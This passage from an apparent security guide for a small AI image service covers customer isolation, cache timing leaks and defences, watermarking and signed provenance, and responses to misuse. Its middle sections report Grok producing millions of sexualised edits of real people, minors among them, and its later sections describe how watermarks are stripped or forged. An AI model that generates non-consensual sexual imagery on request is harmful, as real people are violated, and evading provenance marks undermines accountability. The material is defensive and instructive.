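Separating customers is much harder on a platform that lets them upload models. Loading an uploaded model can run its author's code, so the platform has to assume that every customer can run programs on its servers. Such a program could look for files left by the previous customer, or for keys in the server's settings. It could also contact internal services that trust any request from inside the network, such as a queue that holds everyone's prompts. If it breaks out of its container, it can reach every other customer on the same machine.

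Accepting only file formats that can't carry code helps, but files in those formats can still cause harm. In the Ollama flaw, the attacker supplied numbers and a false size, and the platform's own software caused the harm when it processed them.

The platform should give each customer a separate virtual machine and a processor that nobody else uses at the same time. The machine should hold credentials only for that customer's storage and have no access to internal services, and the platform should erase its disk and memory when the customer leaves. These machines are slow to start because each has to load the model. A model with 60 gigabytes of weights takes 30 seconds to load at 2 gigabytes a second, so a customer who sends requests only occasionally has to wait each time or pay for an idle machine.

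The picture firm can avoid most of this by not accepting models. If it trains adapters for customers on their own pictures, the server should choose the adapter based on the logged-in account. If the server instead accepts an adapter's name from the request, anyone who guesses the name can generate pictures in another customer's style.

### What separation costs

Researchers disagree about how much speed a service loses by giving each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect the loss to be small, because different people rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. But Chu and colleagues found that between 9% and 63% of the work in three collections of prompts could be reused across users. In their tests, separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion.

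Both can be right, because the loss depends on how much identical text comes before the private part. A captioning service that puts one short instruction before a unique photograph loses little. A chat service with an 8,000-token system prompt loses more, but it can let all customers share that prompt and separate only what follows. To do this, it adds the customer's identity to the hash formula at the first private block, which also changes every later hash. Sun and colleagues estimate that splitting the cache at this point would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5%.

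Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, a system that tries to share cached blocks of harmless text between customers while keeping private-looking text separate. It first marks every block as private. Fixed rules and a small language model then check for personal information, with the main model used for doubtful cases, and SafeKV shares the blocks that pass. In long conversations on one large Qwen model, the extra delay was 50% with fully separate caches and 12% with SafeKV. On DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 118% to 34%.

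With SafeKV, the attacker couldn't distinguish cached from uncached sensitive text in over 94% of test periods on average. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has tested the detector against an attacker who adapts to it. The detector also looks mainly for personal details such as names and bank accounts, and could easily mistake an unannounced product's name for an ordinary word.

A second safeguard tracks the number of different users who reuse a block, divided by the number of times they reuse it. The paper says in one place that the alarm is triggered when this ratio rises too high, and in another that it is triggered when the ratio stays too low. The difference matters because an attacker can raise the ratio by spreading requests over many accounts or lower it by using one. *Mirage* (2026) describes a newer defence that shares even sensitive text and disguises the response times once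 it detects probing, so it also depends on recognising the attacker.

Confidential computing protects data from the cloud company. The processor encrypts its memory so that the company can't read it, and provides signed evidence of which software is running. Zhou and colleagues report that this slows most language-model requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper processors, and barely slows large models. It doesn't separate customers inside the same serving program, so a shared cache would presumably still leak information through response times. Computing directly on encrypted data would give stronger protection, but one system needed about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or nearly three days for an 800-token answer.

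| Measure | What still leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | Packet sizes; anything a software flaw exposes | First token 2 to 39% later on two Llama models; over twice as late in the worst test |
| Shared public beginning, separate afterwards | Whether somebody uses that beginning | About 2% more, by estimate |
| SafeKV | Private text that the detector misses | First token 12 to 34% later in long conversations |
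| Padded packets | Timing and total length | A few kilobytes per answer |
| Separate machines | Packet sizes | Idle processors and slow starts |
| Confidential computing | Response times, if customers share a cache | Under 7% for most requests |

### A minimum configuration for a small operator

For the picture firm, separate caches and a well-hidden server are enough to start with. A separate machine makes sense for a business customer who will pay for it, and confidential computing makes sense for a customer who doesn't trust the firm's cloud provider. The settings below cost little, and one person can test them all in an afternoon.

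| Setting | Check that it works |
|---|---|
| The model server accepts connections only from the gateway | From a home connection, try every port on the server's public address; none should answer except the gateway's |
| The gateway requires a key and passes on only requests for pictures and captions | Send a request without a key, then use a customer's key to ask for the list of models; both should fail |
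| The server can't open connections to the internet | Log in to the server and try to upload a file to an outside address |
| The serving program holds no passwords or keys it doesn't need | List the settings the program can read |
| Each customer has a separate cache, chosen by the gateway from the login | Run the four-request test with two test accounts; only the third request should reuse anything |
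| Captions leave the server whole | Record the encrypted traffic for one caption and look for a run of small packets |
| Somebody reads the security notices for the serving software and installs repairs within days | Compare the running version with the latest notice every week |

Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped an attacker from collecting the stolen memory in the Ollama case, even on an unpatched server. The gateway has to set the cache label itself, because a customer who could set it could use another customer's label.

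If the serving software doesn't report cached tokens, the firm can run the cache test by measuring response times, using several hundred fresh random prompts of a few thousand tokens each. Gu and colleagues found that differences in response time can't be distinguished from noise when prompts are short, so a test with a one-line prompt would miss a leak. The firm should repeat all these checks after every update.

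## Tracing generated content and responding to misuse

A service with strong safeguards can still generate an image that harms someone who has never used it. Classifiers block many such requests, but when one gets through, the operator has to investigate, limit the spread, and answer to the victim and often to the authorities. The usual harms are sexual images of real people, fraud and covert influence campaigns. The best-documented case so far is the large number of sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

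### What Grok allowed

xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, mention Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. Virginia's attorney general says the companies opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*.

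Making and sharing a fake sexual image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the image in private, and posting it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that a single public message on X did all four.

Use of Grok to generate images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images for the *New York Times* and checked a selection by hand.

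Two other groups made their own estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics published its estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Fontana and colleagues measured again in the spring, after X restricted the feature.

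| Who measured | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised pictures of real people without their consent | About 3% of conversations with an image |

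The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. People often quote the estimate as a count of child abuse images, but the CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, so not all of these images would be illegal. The January estimates also don't show how many of the adults were real people who had not consented to the images. But even if nine in ten of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images were harmless, there would still be 180,000 harmful ones.

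### The operator's changes

On 8 January, X made its first change, limiting image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably. Payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't make the pictures less harmful. One audit that Fontana and colleagues cite argued that X had simply monetised the feature.

About a week later, X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restriction also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

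For the spring measurement on X, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations and used an open-weight model to examine the 50,041 that contained a usable image from Grok. The model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had requested and received a sexualised picture of a real person. After human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations examined, so many of the model's flags were evidently wrong. The definition was narrower than those used in January, which explains part of the fall since then.

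Users often asked for a series of small edits to clothing, pose or body rather than for a nude picture. A filter that judges each edit separately can pass them all. The people targeted included celebrities, but 22.7% were private individuals.

Removal was also incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X. Anyone with the direct web address could still view some images from deleted posts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit material on Grok.

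### Regulators and courts

Several governments acted within weeks. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) mentions national bans, including in Malaysia, some of which ended after X added safety measures. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

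Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or the user can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. The picture firm could also fall outside the Act while its users see only their own pictures, but adding a public gallery might bring it under new duties.

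Neither investigation has reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that in October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Commission's case was still open on 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An operator can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it assesses its website but not the image tool it added later.

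Courts are also considering who is responsible for misuse. In July, xAI brought its first case against a user, suing a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Later that month, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now speaks for Grok, replies that "bad actors" misused the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections.

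Both sides may be partly right, because a user can commit a crime with a tool that its operator built carelessly. But suing users afterwards does little for the people in the pictures, and a lawsuit against one man barely addresses a problem that involves millions of images.

### Two cases from the companies' own reports

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China, that the company banned. One group posed as ordinary Americans and generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity prices. The other generated cartoons and comments against US tariffs.

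OpenAI linked the accounts through their prompts, which were in simplified Chinese and came through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), and through work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. It also matched the model's outputs to posts on X. Some of the X accounts were created at about the same time, had few followers and had quoted the same post within hours of one another. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI couldn't determine which institution the second group worked for.

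Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who ran a shop for stolen payment-card details behind a web address that imitated the French national police. Software he used had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The wider criminal group also stole keys for AI services from its victims, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations and continue work on the card shop. As in the Storm-2139 case, the account holder was a victim, so an operator who reported the account holder to the police as the culprit would accuse the wrong company.

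These reports are useful for learning how people misuse these services, but they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. Each company can also report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so a rise in published cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Outsiders usually can't check who was behind the accounts. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centres, and a reader could easily conclude that complaints about their electricity use are Chinese propaganda, although OpenAI itself says that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

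The harm often happens where the generator's operator can't see it. On 3 December, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of these used AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that a public figure had profited from an investment. The company whose model generated the face may have received only a request for a portrait of a man in a suit, so connecting that request to the scam requires a way to trace the image.

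### Signed metadata

People are poor at recognising generated images. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants judged AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time. Software can identify them more reliably if the generator marks its output.

A provider can make generated content traceable by attaching a signed record to it. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a firm's model generates a picture, the server records what made it and when, computes a hash of the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the firm's public certificate. If somebody changes the picture afterwards, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed record of the change.

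The record is easy to lose because it is separate from the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many sites discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, but an attacker can sometimes get a legitimate device to sign something false. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. A valid signature therefore proves who signed a record, but whether the record is true depends on how well the signer controls its equipment.

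### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. Many systems train two neural networks together, one to make changes too small to notice and the other to detect them after the image is cropped, compressed or recoloured. Google's SynthID is the most widely used system. Google reported in 2025 that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID, and its Gemini app can check a picture for the mark.

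A watermark can also carry a reference number for each picture, which the firm could look up in its records. A 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion unique references. The number should be random, because a watermark containing the customer's account name would identify the customer to anyone who learned to read it.

Attackers can remove watermarks without the key. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the detector and works regardless of which system made the mark. The attack cut detection rates to 43% or lower, even for marks that alter a picture's structure. Another generator can also redraw a picture without the mark. These attacks take some effort and may slightly damage the picture, so a careless user will often leave the mark in place.

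Forging a watermark can do more harm than removing one. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) showed that an attacker could copy certain watermarks from a single picture onto an unrelated one, using a different model from the one that made the marked picture. These watermarks are patterns in a diffusion model's starting noise, and the forger computes noise that contains the same pattern. An attacker could make a real photograph of a crime look generated, or blame the picture firm for an image it never made. The firm should therefore check its records before confirming that it made a marked picture.

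### Testing text for a watermark

A language model usually has several acceptable choices for the next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to use this freedom to watermark text. At each step, the serving software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to select a random share γ of the vocabulary. It then slightly raises the scores of these favoured tokens. Readers don't notice the watermark because the favoured set changes at every step.

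To test a text, the detector uses the key to reconstruct each set and counts the favoured tokens, g, among all T tokens. Somebody who doesn't know the key will hit a favoured token with probability γ each time. The expected count is therefore γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)), and the test measures how far the actual count is above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose the text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the detector counts 80 favoured tokens. Then

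z = (80 − 0.25 × 200) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 / 6.12 ≈ 4.9.

About one in 450,000 unmarked texts would reach a count of 80 or more by chance. A count that high is strong evidence that a single suspicious text is marked, but a platform that checked 10 million unmarked posts could still wrongly flag about 22.

The result depends heavily on the text's length. If a 20-token caption has the same share of favoured tokens, 8 out of 20, z is only 1.5, which is too low to prove that the model generated it. The picture firm therefore can't rely on this method for its captions. Text is also hard to mark where the next word is nearly fixed, as "years" is after "four score and seven".

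Editing weakens the mark. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens, the untouched half will contain about 40 favoured tokens and the new half about 25. With 65 in total, z falls to 2.4. In practice, z usually falls further because changing one token also changes the favoured set for the next.

An attacker can also learn to imitate the mark by collecting many marked answers and studying which tokens follow which others unusually often. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reports that an attacker could remove and forge marks from leading schemes for less than $50, with an average success rate of over 80%.

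### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture without a mark may be a photograph, a generated picture that has lost its mark, or the output of a generator that never added one. The software released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 added a watermark, but users could turn it off by deleting a line of code. A detector also usually recognises only its own company's marks, so a negative result from Google's detector does little to rule out that a picture was generated elsewhere.

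People may come to trust content simply because it has no label. If the picture firm offers a public detector, it should word a negative result as "we found no mark from our service" and never as "this picture is real".

### Handling a report

Suppose a woman tells the picture firm that a sexual picture of her is circulating, and gives its URL on the firm's site. She may have no account, so the reporting form shouldn't require one. It should ask for the picture's URL or a copy, a way to contact her, and a statement that she didn't consent. Asking for a passport or more photographs would put off many victims. The report should also reach a person quickly. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, X removed no pictures within three weeks when they were reported as non-consensual sexual images, but removed such pictures quickly after copyright complaints.

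Before deleting anything, the firm should save the records of how the picture was made: the prompt, the uploaded photograph, the seed, the model version, the classifiers' scores, the account and the time. Only two or three people should be able to read them. If the picture appears to show a child, staff should not copy it or email it to one another, because possession may itself be a crime. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know of it, and to preserve what they reported for a year.

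Next, the firm should remove the picture without waiting for the investigation to finish. It has to delete every copy it has on record, including those on any content delivery network. An employee who isn't logged in should then open every direct address to confirm that the picture is gone. This check would have caught the leftover images on X. The firm can keep a perceptual hash to block new uploads of the same picture.

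The firm then looks for related accounts and pictures. Searching for other uses of the same source photograph is a good start, since someone who targets a colleague may use several accounts. The signs that reveal account farms also help. But two accounts that uploaded the same photograph of a celebrity may be unrelated.

Banning the user leaves the weakness for others to exploit. Staff should repeat the steps on a private test system to find which control failed. If the classifier passed five small edits that together produced a forbidden picture, the firm needs to compare the final picture with the original upload. It should add the case to its regular tests and search recent pictures for others that passed the same way. Until the fix is ready, it can turn off editing of photographs that show people. That will annoy honest customers, but X's experience suggests that restricting edits one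 garment at a time is worse.

Finally, the firm should tell the woman what it removed, what it couldn't remove and where she can get help. It shouldn't give her the user's name, because the account might have been stolen and she or others might retaliate. The police can request the name through the proper legal process. The firm can send the picture's hash to any other sites that host it.

A small operator may get only a few such reports a year, but the organisations that receive them are under strain. Kelley and colleagues note that NCMEC received over 20 million reports in 2024. In 2023 a single viral meme gave NCMEC its first day with a million reports. It could manage them only because software grouped the copies, which wouldn't work for a million different generated images. An operator that states clearly in its report whether the picture is generated, and which photograph it came from,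 saves investigators from searching for a child who may not exist or overlooking a real one.

### How long to keep records

Tracing and responding to misuse depend on records that the firm would rather not have. A firm that deletes prompts and pictures after 30 days can't investigate a picture that surfaces after 60. Keeping everything for years means storing people's illnesses, fantasies and family photographs, which thieves may steal and courts may demand. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

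A reasonable compromise is to keep the full content for about a month and a smaller record for a year, containing only the picture's reference number, its perceptual hash, the account and the time. At 100 bytes per record, a service generating 100,000 pictures a day would need less than 4 gigabytes to store a year of records. When a report arrives, the firm can find the account and preserve whatever content remains.

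Even the small record creates a privacy risk, because anyone who has both the record and a picture can find out who made the picture. A government might use it to identify someone who generated an image of its president as a clown. The firm should encrypt the records, require two people to approve each search, and log every search. It should also tell users how long it keeps the records. The firm could offer shorter retention to customers who give up the ability to publish, since pictures that never leave a customer's account are less likely to need tracing.

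### Duties in force in December 2026

An operator can be subject to several countries' laws at once, because the laws that apply usually depend on where its users are as well as where it is based.

| Place | Duty or offence | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
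| EU | No AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| US | Platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 |
| UK | Creating a non-consensual intimate image, or asking someone to create one, is an offence | 6 February 2026 |
| China | Visible labels on generated content and hidden ones in its metadata | 1 September 2025 |

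The EU's marking rule, in Article 50 of its AI Act, applies to whoever provides an AI system under their own name, so the picture firm probably can't rely on the maker of its open-weight model to do the marking. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, which allows for captions too short to hold a watermark. Standard editing that doesn't substantially change the input is exempt. A business that publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art.

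The EU's new ban covers both apps sold to "nudify" people and systems that lack reasonable safety measures against the images those apps make. A general image service therefore has to be able to show what it did to prevent such images, and the records of its launch tests would help. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones, and the unfinished case against X lends her doubt some support.

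The US deadline comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also makes publishing such images a crime, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, so it might apply to the picture firm's gallery but not to a private generator. Following the 48-hour limit everywhere is simpler than arguing about the definition. Civil liberties groups have warned that people may use false requests to remove lawful pictures, so the firm should let users appeal removals.

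In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

China's rules require the hidden label to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months. A provider that deleted all records after 30 days would break the rules for these users.

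### Where banned users go

A banned user can download an open-weight model, perhaps one already modified to stop refusing requests, and continue on their own computer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the provider's rules and usage records don't cover this use. The output may also have no watermark, and the victim may have no operator to report it to.

The Grok episode is the best evidence that requiring more effort still reduces misuse. Tools for making sexual fakes had been available for years, yet Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Videos take more work than pictures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a difference that large suggests that most of Grok's users would not have installed a model to make such images.

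Friction deters committed users much less. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, where a new US law did not reduce activity. The influence campaigns OpenAI reported are harder to interpret. Their operators used ChatGPT through VPNs when they could have run Chinese open-weight models unmonitored, and OpenAI says it can't determine why. They may have done so for convenience, but it meant OpenAI could read their prompts, connect their accounts and publish what they had been doing.
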